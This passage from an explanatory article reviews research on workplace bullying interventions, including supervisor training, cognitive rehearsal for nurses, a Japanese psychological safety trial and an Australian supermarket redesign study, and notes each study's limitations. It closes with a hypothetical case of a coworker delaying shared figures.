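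Later reviews are a little more hopeful. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Díaz-Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions against bullying at work*, combined 19 studies and linked less bullying to several approaches, including education, training supervisors to be supportive and rehearsing replies to hostile remarks. They warned of a notable risk of bias and of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. Much of the research on rehearsing replies concerns nurses, and even there Jeong, Jung and Baek (2024), in *Effectiveness of cognitive rehearsal programs for the prevention of workplace bullying*, found only nine eligible studies among 11,048 articles.

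*Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying* (Kobayashi, 2025) reports a randomised trial with mixed results. Departments at a Japanese pharmaceutical plant either received a three-hour session on handling stress and speaking openly or waited for it. About six months later, scores for bullying "situations", such as subordinates feeling intimidated by their superiors, had fallen in the trained group (*d* = 0.28, a small effect) and risen in the other. Scores for bullying behaviours did not change significantly, but they were already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to improve. Only five departments received the training, and one of them made up more than a third of the trained group, so a new manager there could have affected the result.

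Training witnesses to step in is another possibility. *Outcomes of a Proximal Workplace Intervention Against Workplace Bullying and Harassment* (Einarsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned randomised trial of such training among Norwegian industrial workers, but the results do not appear to be available yet.

Civility programmes may have the least effect on people like Daniel, who is already courteous. Changing how managers organise work is more promising, because it can remove the opportunities he uses. *Changing the Underlying Conditions Relevant to Workplace Bullying through Organisational Redesign* (Li, Tuckey and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to do this in ten Australian supermarkets. Staff and managers identified problems with working hours, performance management and relationships, then designed changes together.

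Bullying complaints in the ten stores fell from 0.80 to 0.10 per store, or from eight to one in total. In 252 other stores they rose from 0.44 to 0.60 per store. Employees in the ten stores also reported fewer negative acts after the changes, though there was no comparison survey in the other stores. The company chose the ten stores, which began with nearly twice the complaint rate of the others, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Other grievances rose in both groups, which suggests that staff had not simply stopped complaining.

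The study did not test changes aimed at covert aggression, but the same approach could apply. If the figures Ines needs went straight into a folder she shared with Daniel, he couldn't hold them back until the evening before her deadline, and nobody would have to prove his motive for delaying them.
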